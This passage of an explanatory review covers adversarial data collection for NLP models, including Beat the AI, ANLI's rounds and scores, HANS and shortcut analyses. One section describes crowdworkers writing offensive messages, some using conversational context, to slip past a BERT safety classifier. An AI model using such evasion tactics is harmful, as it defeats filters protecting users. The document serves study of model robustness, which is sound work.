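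A question that fools a model is not necessarily a better training example. Models trained on data from the setting with the highest verified model error rate scored lower on both tests in the table than those trained on data from the fastest setting. Bartolo and colleagues report that assisted collection led to better models on a variety of tasks, and it did on the questions written against BERT and RoBERTa. But on MRQA, no assisted setting matched the 58.8 reached with data from unassisted workers who had a model in the loop. The assistants trained on AdversarialQA had learned to imitate the kind of question used in the tests where their data did best, so some of the gain may come from that similarity.

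## Repeated rounds and the Adversarial NLI dataset

For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues collected only one round of questions against each of three models. A single round gives a sample of the mistakes that one version of a model makes. Training on that sample corrects many of them, but it also changes weights throughout the network, so the new version makes some mistakes that the old one didn't. The first round's data may not include these, because its writers were looking for the old version's weaknesses. To find the new weaknesses, researchers have to put the retrained model in the loop and ask people to fool it again, a process called *dynamic adversarial data collection*.

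If B is the ordinary training data, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the examples from each round, the model after round i is

fᵢ = train(B ∪ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dᵢ)

and people write Dᵢ₊₁ against fᵢ. Each version trains on all the earlier rounds, so that it doesn't lose what it learned from them.

### Offensive messages

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of the idea in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. Their model had to recognise offensive messages, a task in which real users often try to avoid detection. They started with a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but the model marked as safe. A message counted as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".

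A worker could earn five points per session and had two tries for each point, but the points brought no extra pay. After collecting 1,000 messages that fooled the model, Dinan and colleagues retrained it on them together with the Wikipedia comments and began the next round. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original model and the newest version.

Workers earned an average of 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of submitted messages that got through fell from 74% to 31% and then to 18%. The need to fool two models explains little of this fall, because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the newest version but not the original.

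The table shows each version's F1 score for recognising offensive messages from each round. F1 is calculated here over offensive messages instead of words. The last column shows scores for a comparison model trained on 3,000 offensive messages that people wrote with no model in the loop.

| Test messages | Original model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Standard data collection |
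| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |

The zeros follow from the procedure, since each round kept only messages that the models in the loop had missed. The version from after round 1 was not in the loop in round 3, and its score of 32.1 means it caught at least a fifth of the round 3 messages. The version from after round 2 had missed all of them, so retraining had introduced some weaknesses as well as removing others. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each round's test set has only 100 offensive messages.

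Dinan and colleagues then had people attack the final version by writing offensive replies in a conversation. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The workers' average rose again, to 2.89 points. Three rounds had made the model harder to fool with single messages, but people found new ways to fool it once they could use the context.

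The gains came with a drop of about five points in the score on Wikipedia comments. The safe messages in the new test sets came from a separate collection of friendly chat, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising that style. The procedure also relied on each writer's judgement of what was offensive.

### Writing and checking one example

A team that included two of the same researchers then applied the method to natural language inference on a larger scale, with other people checking the labels. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected three rounds of data, which together form the dataset known as ANLI. Each round had five steps:

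1. *Assign a task.* A worker receives a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label. The instructions describe the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither of the two.
2. *Write a hypothesis.* The worker writes a sentence that has the target label, given the passage.
3. *Test it on the model.* The worker sees the probability that the model assigns to each label. If the model chooses the target label, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later ones. If the model chooses another label, the worker explains why it might have been wrong.
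4. *Verify the label.* Two other people label each pair that fooled the model. If both agree with the writer, the pair counts as a verified error. If only one does, a third person decides.
5. *Retrain.* The researchers divide the new pairs into training, development and test sets. They train a new model on all the training data so far and put it in the loop for the next round.

In one example from round 2, the passage defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons, which work at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment, possibly because all the main terms of the hypothesis occur in the passage. The worker explained that melee weapons are good only for hand-to-hand combat, not ranged combat. One verifier agreed with the contradiction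 label, a second chose neutral, and a third chose contradiction. The neutral vote is defensible, since the passage doesn't quite rule out that some melee weapons also work at a distance.

If the verifiers agreed on a label different from the writer's, Nie and colleagues adopted the verifiers' label and used the pair only for training. They discarded pairs on which the verifiers disagreed. The development and test sets contain only pairs that the model got wrong and for which verifiers confirmed the writer's label.

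ANLI's training set is much less selective, because it also includes all the hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, which nobody verified. The published error rates imply that no more than about 6% or 7% of the training pairs are verified errors, so most of the training data consists of failed attempts to fool a model.

### Pay, ensembles and reserved writers

Pay rose in each round as the task became harder. Workers also received a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed verification, so a mislabelled hypothesis was unlikely to earn them the bonus.

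Round 1 used a single BERT model in the loop. For rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so a worker who discovered a quirk of one copy might not get that copy again. Bartolo and colleagues suggested much the same approach for question answering.

Nie and colleagues also reserved some workers for the test set and kept their sentences out of the training data. A model that had learned the habits of particular writers instead of the task would do worse on these workers' sentences.

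### Three rounds

The model for round 2 trained on SNLI, MNLI, the first round's data and an NLI version of FEVER, a set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The model for round 3 also trained on the second round's data. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters. Round 3 added news, fiction, instructions from the website WikiHow, and transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates.

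| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa, several copies | RoBERTa, several copies |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and other genres |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Model errors before verification (%) | 29.68 | 16.59 | 17.47 |
| Verified model error rate (%) | 18.33 | 8.07 | 8.60 |
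| Mean number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mean seconds per verified error | 199 | 355 | 284 |

The whole dataset has 162,865 training pairs, 3,200 development pairs and 3,200 test pairs. The training set grew with each round partly because stronger models were harder to fool, so workers had to write more sentences to find enough errors for the test set. Most of the sentences that failed to fool the model went into the training set.

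The verified model error rate fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 2, but besides retraining, round 2 also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, used several copies of the model instead of one, and added FEVER to the training data. The number of tries may also have risen partly because workers were allowed ten attempts instead of five.

The comparison between rounds 2 and 3 is cleaner, because both used RoBERTa and the same limit. The overall error rate rose slightly, from 8.07% to 8.60%, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.92%, and workers needed an average of 7.4 tries. Wikipedia passages account for about a fifth of the round 3 data, so the rate on the other genres must have been about 9%. The model was harder to fool on the kind of text used in the earlier rounds, but the new genres gave workers other ways to fool it. Workers never tested the round 2 model on those genres, so the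 error rates can't show whether retraining made the model harder to fool on them too.

Verification removed a large share of the apparent model errors. Verifiers confirmed about 62% of them in round 1, but only about 49% in rounds 2 and 3. A drop like this is expected as a model improves. If workers mislabel sentences at a constant rate while the model makes fewer real mistakes, worker mistakes will cause a larger share of the disagreements between them. Without verification, the model would have appeared to be wrong more than one time in six in round 3.

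The labels on the pairs that passed seem about as reliable as those of earlier datasets. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.68 and 0.72 in each round's development and test sets, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. A linguist who reviewed 500 development pairs per round considered 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable. The kappa figures somewhat overstate agreement, however, because these sets contain only pairs on which most people had already agreed.

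### What RoBERTa learned from each round

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on more and more of the data and tested it on all three rounds, where guessing would get about 33% right.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| The above and FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
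| The above and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| The above and round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| The above and round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Each round's training data greatly improved the score on that round's test set. The round 1 data raised RoBERTa's score on round 1 by 15 points, but annotators then wrote the round 2 examples, on which it scored 19.3%. Adding the round 2 data raised that score to 44.3%, and annotators again wrote examples on which the retrained model did worse than guessing. Scores on SNLI and MNLI hardly changed throughout.

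The 19.3 and 20.4 are the scores of the models in the loop. They aren't zero, because a worker only had to fool one randomly chosen copy, and another copy might answer correctly. But they are well below 33%, so the copies shared most of the weaknesses that workers found.

These two scores can't show whether training on earlier rounds helps with later ones, since Nie and colleagues chose each later test set for that model's failures. BERT gives a fairer indication because annotators weren't trying to fool it after round 1. Trained on SNLI and MNLI alone, it scored 28.9% on round 2 and 28.8% on round 3. Adding round 1's data raised its round 2 score to 32.6%, and then adding round 2's data raised its round 3 score to 33.4%, both about chance level. Adding round 3's data raised its score on that round to 46.1%. The comparison may be slightly too pessimistic, because people wrote the later examples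 to fool a related model with much the same training, but it suggests that training on one round did little to prepare a model for the next.

Even when trained on all the data, RoBERTa scored below 50% on rounds 2 and 3, only two or three points above a RoBERTa trained and tested on the hypotheses alone. The full model's scores on these rounds were also lower than they would have been with a different model in the loop.

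The fully trained RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the combined test set and 49.7% on the part from reserved writers. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible and conclude that their models don't rely too much on writing styles. But RoBERTa had no such gap before it trained on any ANLI data, when it scored 31.1% on the combined set and 31.4% on the reserved part. The fully trained BERT and XLNet (another pre-trained network) had similar gaps, of five and three points. This suggests that the models learned some habits of the familiar writers, although most of the improvement carried over to the reserved writers.

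### The comparison at equal size

More training data usually helps, whatever its source, so Nie and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. One contained only SNLI and MNLI pairs, while the other replaced some of these with ANLI pairs. They made the comparison at two sizes, the larger equal to SNLI and MNLI combined. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the development sets.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI, matched |
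| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller set, no ANLI | 45.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Smaller set, part ANLI | 72.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Larger set, no ANLI | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Larger set, part ANLI | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

Replacing part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with ANLI pairs raised accuracy by between 9 and 28 points on the three ANLI rounds. Since the pairs replaced other data rather than adding to it, the amount of data can't explain the gains. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI did not drop meaningfully, even though the models trained on fewer examples from those datasets.

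Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarially collected data is more efficient. It is more efficient for improving performance on ANLI, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial collection. ANLI has long passages, mostly from Wikipedia, while SNLI's premises are single captions. ANLI's training and test pairs also come from the same collection process. Nie and colleagues did not collect ordinary hypotheses about the same passages, written with no model in the loop, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the effort to fool a model.

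Verified errors were much more useful for training than the same number of unverified examples, especially in the later rounds. This is more direct evidence for the value of examples that fool a model, though the verified examples probably also have more accurate labels.

### The stress tests

The *NLI stress tests*, which other researchers built with simple rules in 2018, are a more independent check. Each targets one difficulty, such as antonyms, numbers or spelling errors. Nie and colleagues also used the hard part of SNLI, the pairs that a model gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. The table compares RoBERTa models trained with and without ANLI. For tests with two versions, it gives results on the one based on MNLI's matched genres.

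| Test | SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | The same and ANLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Long sentences | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 84.5 | 84.7 |

Training on ANLI helped a lot with numbers and somewhat with antonyms, but changed the other results by half a point or less. The gain on numbers makes sense because writers in the first two rounds often fooled the models with dates and ages. Nie and colleagues also say the training is particularly useful for negation and word overlap, but this comparison doesn't support that. RoBERTa does far better on both of those tests than the systems in the original 2018 study, but it achieves nearly all of that improvement without ANLI.

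So the models learned skills that carried over to tests from another source, but mainly those the writers had happened to test. The gains on ANLI's own test sets are much larger and make the models look more generally robust than they are.

### From GPT-3 to PaLM 2

Soon after ANLI appeared, researchers began to test large language models on it without fine-tuning, sometimes with a few solved examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to chance on the first two rounds and slightly better on the third, even with 50 solved examples. Greater size alone helped little. A model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3 scored only 39.6% on round 2, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

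Other changes helped more. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, a model somewhat smaller than GPT-3 and fine-tuned to follow written instructions. FLAN beat GPT-3 on every round without any solved examples. Fine-tuned networks also improved. *NOPE* (2021) reports results for DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, trained on ANLI and the three older datasets. A comparison in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) shows that the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 had roughly caught up with such fine-tuned models.

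| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa (2019), fine-tuned on ANLI | – | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 50 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 40.2 |
| FLAN (2021) | 0 | 47.7 | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| DeBERTa (2021), fine-tuned on ANLI | – | 80 | 62.3 | 60.5 |
| PaLM (2022) | 1 | 52.6 | 48.7 | 52.3 |
| PaLM 2, largest (2023) | 1 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 67.1 |

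DeBERTa's scores are for the development sets and the test conditions varied, so small differences mean little. But over three years, language models not fine-tuned on ANLI improved from little better than guessing to roughly two-thirds correct on the harder rounds.

The next few years brought less visible progress, partly because fewer developers reported the test. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, write that GPT-3's was the only major language model release to include an NLI benchmark. This is an overstatement, since Google's own report on PaLM 2 included the scores that the Falcon paper cites, but NLI benchmarks had clearly become less popular. Madaan and colleagues tested six models from Meta and Mistral on five NLI datasets and found ANLI the hardest. On its third round, even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored no higher than 70%, while the best scores on some other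 datasets were between 80% and 90%.

### Scores in 2026

In the newest broad comparison, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on all three rounds and reran the original fine-tuned RoBERTa.

| Model | Average accuracy over the three rounds (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 |
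| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa (2019), fine-tuned on ANLI | 56.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 |

RoBERTa, a network from 2019, surprisingly performed at about the same level as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It had the advantage of being trained on ANLI, and the test conditions probably held the newer models back. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the same prompt for every model and switched reasoning off, except in Grok 4.7, which can't run without it. The DeepSeek and Muse Glimmer models also tended to favour one label, which lowers accuracy even when a model can partly tell the labels apart. Grok's result comes from only the first 400 items of each task.

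OLMo 3 32B, a newer model that had no part in the data collection, also did worse on each successive round. After a correction for its preference among the labels, it scored 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3. The later rounds are therefore harder in some general way, not just for RoBERTa.

A model could also score well because ANLI was in its pre-training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for exact matches. They found text from about 70% of the premises in each of the first two rounds, which is unsurprising because those passages come from Wikipedia. But they found only 18 of the 719 longer hypotheses in the three rounds. To memorise an answer, a model needs to see the hypothesis and its label. Whether a premise occurred in the training data also made no consistent difference to how well models coped with missing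 words. Madaan and colleagues also found no convincing sign that overlap with the training data raised scores. Neither check can detect reworded copies, and the training data of most commercial models isn't public.

Researchers still use ANLI, mostly as a difficult NLI dataset. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, used round 3 to study whether a prompt should contain many short examples or a few long ones. They tested six models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families, whose best macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) were between 50 and 67. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) tested a method that replaces sentences with graphs of simple facts. This lowered the score by 1.9 points on image captions but by 14 on ANLI, where the answer often depends on a detail that the graph leaves out.

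On these figures, ANLI is not saturated. But neither Talman and Chatzikyriakidis nor Perez and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The best current systems may well score higher than 78% if given time to reason. It's also unclear what a perfect reader would score, because some labels are debatable.

HellaSwag, the adversarially filtered dataset from the same year, has not stayed difficult for as long as ANLI. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that one recent model scored 95.5% on HellaSwag, about the same as people, but only 73.9% on ANLI.

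## What the failures showed about shortcuts

A wrong answer doesn't show how a model reached it. Researchers have often treated failures on distractors as evidence of shortcuts, and for AddSent the argument is roughly this:

1. The added sentence shares most of its words with the question and contains a phrase of the right type, but it doesn't answer the question.
2. It rarely misleads people.
3. The model takes its answer from that sentence.
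4. So the model was choosing answers by matching words and answer types.

This is plausible, but it doesn't strictly follow. The distractor sentence could have caused the failures for some other reason, for example because few paragraphs in the model's training data ended with a sudden change of subject. If word matching is the cause, failures should be more common where the words match better.

### Which distractors worked

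Jia and Liang looked for such patterns among the questions that their four main models had answered exactly right without a distractor. They also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures to see how the added sentences differed from the questions. A name had changed in 75 cases, a word had become its antonym in 33, and a number or date had changed in 17 (some sentences had more than one change). Most of the added sentences were therefore close copies of the questions, though a few were not. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". That isn't the right kind of answer to a "how" question, so sharing words with the question seems to have been enough to make the model choose an answer from the added sentence.

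The models took 96.6% of their new wrong answers from the added sentence. If that sentence had merely disrupted their processing, their wrong answers would probably have come from all over the paragraph. People coped well with the distractors and took only 27.3% of their new wrong answers from the added sentence. In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF model selected more than 29 words, the length of the longest answer in SQuAD's development set. BiDAF chooses the start and end of its answer independently, and Jia and Liang think the distractor attracted the end but not the start.

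This shows that the added sentence attracted the models, but not what in the sentence attracted them. Two further patterns suggest that it was the shared words:

- *Exact matches with the original paragraph protected the models.* Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% had a run of four words in common with the original paragraph. Among its failures, only 21.0% did. In terms of odds, a question with such a match was about 2.7 times as likely to survive the distractor.
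- *Short questions were safer.* Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures.

AddSent's distractors fool models less often on short questions because AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. One change leaves many matching words in a long question but may leave almost none in a short one. Length should make little difference to a reader who checks whether the sentence is about the right person and event, since one wrong name rules it out, but it makes a large difference to a program that counts matching words.

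Question length also can't explain the result for four-word matches. Longer questions have more chances to contain such a match, so if length alone mattered, the matches should have been more common among the failures. Both patterns are correlations, and questions that repeat the passage may be easier in other ways. But together with the location of the wrong answers, they make word matching by far the best explanation.

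The evidence that models rely on matching answer types is weaker. AddSent nearly always supplies a fake answer of the right type, so there is no comparison with distractors that lack one.

### What people changed to beat a model

If models depend on matching words, people trying to beat them should learn to avoid the passage's wording. The questions in *Beat the AI* fit this prediction.

| Average number of words | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
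| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest run shared by question and passage | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Length of the answer | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Bartolo and colleagues also found that questions with less overlap were harder for all three models. However, they had instructed writers to avoid words from the paragraph and to ask hard questions. SQuAD's writers got similar advice about wording but had no model to beat, so it's hard to say how much of the fall from 3.0 to 2.2 came from what the writers discovered themselves. The further fall from 2.2 to 2.0 is a cleaner comparison because the instructions were the same for all three models, but the difference is tiny.

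The changes in question and answer types are harder to attribute to this advice. Writers with a model in the loop asked fewer "when" and "how" questions and more "which", "where" and "why" questions. Their answers were less often dates, names or numbers and more often ordinary noun phrases or clauses. A passage may contain only one date, so a model that looks for a date will often get a "when" question right, but a "why" question narrows the possible answers much less. Bartolo and colleagues take the shift as a sign that the models were good at matching answer types, and it is probably the best evidence for that part of the argument.

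They then classified 100 questions from each dataset by what a reader has to do to answer them. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. These more often involved paraphrase, outside knowledge or facts from several places in the passage. Questions written against stronger models required outside knowledge and combining facts even more often. Explicit answers are also common outside SQuAD, since 42% of the questions in Natural Questions, which people had typed into a search engine, had them.

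A question that avoids the passage's wording also demands more understanding. A model could fail on it because a shortcut no longer works, or because the question is too hard even for a model that answered easier ones without shortcuts. Human scores also fell as the model in the loop got stronger, which suggests that at least some of the difficulty comes from the understanding the questions require.

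### The inferences that fooled each round's model

Researchers also tried to identify directly what made ANLI difficult. The linguist who reviewed 500 development pairs per round for Nie and colleagues also labelled the kinds of inference the pairs required. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, extended the labelling to all 3,200 development pairs, which took a linguist several hundred hours. A second expert labelled 200 of the pairs and agreed with the linguist on 92% of decisions about the main categories. The table gives the share of pairs in each category, and a pair can belong to several.

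| What the inference depends on (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Word meanings, negation, conjunctions and comparisons | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| What a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Wordplay, implication or rearranged grammar | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Outside facts or plausibility | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

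One premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film. The writer's hypothesis was that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". This was true in 2019, but the model labelled it a contradiction. Labelling the pair correctly requires doing arithmetic, knowing the current year and noticing that two films share a title. The hypothesis is no longer true, because the films are now 48 and 22 years old.

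Reported figures for numerical inference in round 3 differ. The original ANLI paper gives 10% in its table and 17% in its text. The table's three-round average of 27% fits the 10% figure, but the complete count by Williams and colleagues gives 20.3% for round 3, which is closer to 17%. On any of these figures, numerical inference became much less common.

The change in source texts explains the large drop in numerical inference in round 3 better than the idea that the model learned to handle numbers and writers moved on to something else. Williams and colleagues suggest that idea as a possible reason for the small drop in round 2. Numerical inference occurs in 39.7% of pairs about Wikipedia passages, but only 17.2% of those about news, 10.5% of those about instructions and 3.5% of those about fiction. Comparing these figures with the totals for each round suggests that about 40% of the Wikipedia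 pairs in round 3 still depended on numbers, about the same share as in round 1. The estimate is rough because there are only 200 such pairs, but it gives little sign that numbers had stopped working as a way to fool the model.

A more basic limitation is that these sets contain only the model's verified errors. If 40% of the errors involve numbers, numbers may be just as common in everything people wrote, since Wikipedia articles often open with dates. Showing that numbers were a particular weakness would also require labeling the attempts that failed to fool the model. The labels also describe what a person needs to find the right answer, not what led the model to the wrong one. The analysis is therefore a good guide to what ANLI tests, but it reveals little about which shortcuts the models used.

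### Scores without the premise

Hypothesis-only models, which are trained without the premises, give more direct evidence about one kind of shortcut. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI, with and without the premises. They also trained a hypothesis-only model on just SNLI and MNLI.

| RoBERTa's accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the premise, all training data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
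| Hypothesis only, all training data | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI and MNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |

Seeing the premise raised the model's accuracy by 24 points in round 1, but by less than three in rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues considered two explanations. The test pairs might be so hard that the premise barely helps, or the training data might be too poor to teach a model how to use the premise.

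Models may have scored poorly on ANLI because its training data was poor or because its test sets were too difficult. To find out which, "Adversarial NLI" trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone and tested it on MNLI. The model scored about 86%, the same as BERT trained on almost six times as many pairs from SNLI and MNLI. The paper concluded that the training data was good and the test sets were too difficult.

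The comparison slightly favors ANLI because it involves two different networks. RoBERTa itself scored 90.8% on MNLI after training on SNLI and MNLI. But another of their results is stronger evidence for the conclusion. RoBERTa scored 86.3% on MNLI's matched genres when they trained it on ANLI with the premises, but only 51.9% when they trained it on the hypotheses alone. A model can therefore learn from ANLI to make good use of a premise, at least on easier pairs.

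In rounds 2 and 3, keeping only the pairs that RoBERTa got wrong also removed many pairs where the premise would have helped it. XLNet, which was not used to select the pairs, scored 50.7% and 48.3% on those rounds, about five points above the hypothesis-only RoBERTa. Selection therefore probably explains part of the small gap between RoBERTa with and without the premise, but most of the difficulty seems to be real.

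The hypothesis-only scores also show that ANLI has artifacts of its own. One score, 49.7%, is 16 points above chance, though Nie and colleagues describe the scores as slightly above it. The cues differ from those in the older datasets, because the model trained on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses did no better than chance. One would expect this if writers had to fool a model that had already learned the old cues. A hypothesis containing "not" would be more likely to fool that model if the correct label was entailment or neutral, and a new model could then learn the reversed pattern. However, nobody has shown that the cues arose this way.

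Single words and word pairs are often enough to predict the label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on these features, and it scored between 42.0% and 43.1% on each round of ANLI, compared with 54.3% on MNLI. Adversarial collection seems to have reduced this kind of artifact without removing it.

### HANS and shortcuts named in advance

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) named three suspected shortcuts and then built HANS, a test that a model using them would fail. Naming the shortcuts first matters because it is easy to find one that fits a set of failures after the fact. Each shortcut, which the paper calls a *heuristic*, is the assumption that a premise entails certain hypotheses made from its own words.

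| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Pair on which this fails | MNLI training pairs for / against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | Anything made only of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

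The counts show why a model might learn these heuristics. Pairs that support lexical overlap outnumber those that contradict it by about eight to one. Even the 261 contradicting pairs may not stop a model from learning the heuristic, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those with a rule about negation and keep the heuristic for everything else.

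For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible. They then tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI.

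All four models almost always answered correctly when the premise did entail the hypothesis. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing between the two labels would give 50%. This is more informative than a general drop in accuracy, because a model that simply handled strange sentences badly should make mistakes in both directions. These models made nearly all of theirs in the direction the heuristics predict.

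Unlike the models, crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of HANS pair (75% and 77%). They still found HANS hard, with an overall accuracy of 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Linguists scored 97% on HANS.

HANS can't distinguish a model that uses lexical overlap from one that answers "entailment" to any short, artificial-looking pair, because all of its hypotheses consist of words from the premise. BERT followed neither rule consistently. It scored 39% on pairs like the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

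BERT's 0% is striking because the model could probably tell subjects from objects. Earlier work had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires at least some of that knowledge. McCoy and colleagues think that training on MNLI did not teach BERT how to use this knowledge for inference. If so, the failure shows that BERT used a shortcut but not that it lacked the skill, and different training data alone might correct it.

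Adding 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI greatly improved scores on new HANS pairs. It also helped on a separate dataset about comparisons, especially with short sentences. Results were mixed on templates left out of training. BERT learned to distinguish some adverbs it had not trained on, such as "certainly" and "probably". But when it had seen only passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis, it scored 0% on passive sentences that did, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

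### Unusual sentences and missing training examples

The objection that a test is strange applies more strongly to some of the other datasets. One of the NLI stress tests only adds the phrase "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis. A model that handles ordinary English well may still fail this test because nothing in its training resembled it.

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed a way to investigate such failures. They fine-tuned a model on a small number of examples from the difficult test, then measured its scores on both that test and the original one. If both scores are high, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither changes, the model itself may be unable to learn what the difficult test requires. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because one of them has artifacts of its own.

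They tried this with two older models on each task:

- *Word overlap and negation.* These tests add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. With 100 examples, one model recovered more than 90% of its loss without doing worse on MNLI.
- *Spelling errors and long premises.* Fine-tuning barely helped. One of the models had lost only 2.5 points on long premises to begin with, so there was little to recover.
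- *Numerical reasoning.* One model recovered completely after 100 examples and the other after 750, but both became worse on MNLI.
- *AddSent-style distractors.* With 400 examples, BiDAF recovered more than 60% of its loss, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%.

A model can recover quickly without acquiring the missing skill. Liu and colleagues doubted that anyone could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and found that three simple rules get more than 80% of the numerical test right. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. RoBERTa's 80.6% on this test after training on ANLI is therefore weaker evidence of numerical reasoning than it appears. With the distractors, BiDAF probably learned to ignore the last sentence, as it had in Jia and Liang's retraining experiment.

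The method identifies failures that are easy to train away, but it can't show whether a shortcut or unfamiliar input caused them, because a few examples could correct either problem. The patterns within the failures are more useful for finding the cause, and on AddSent and HANS they point to shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in large language models

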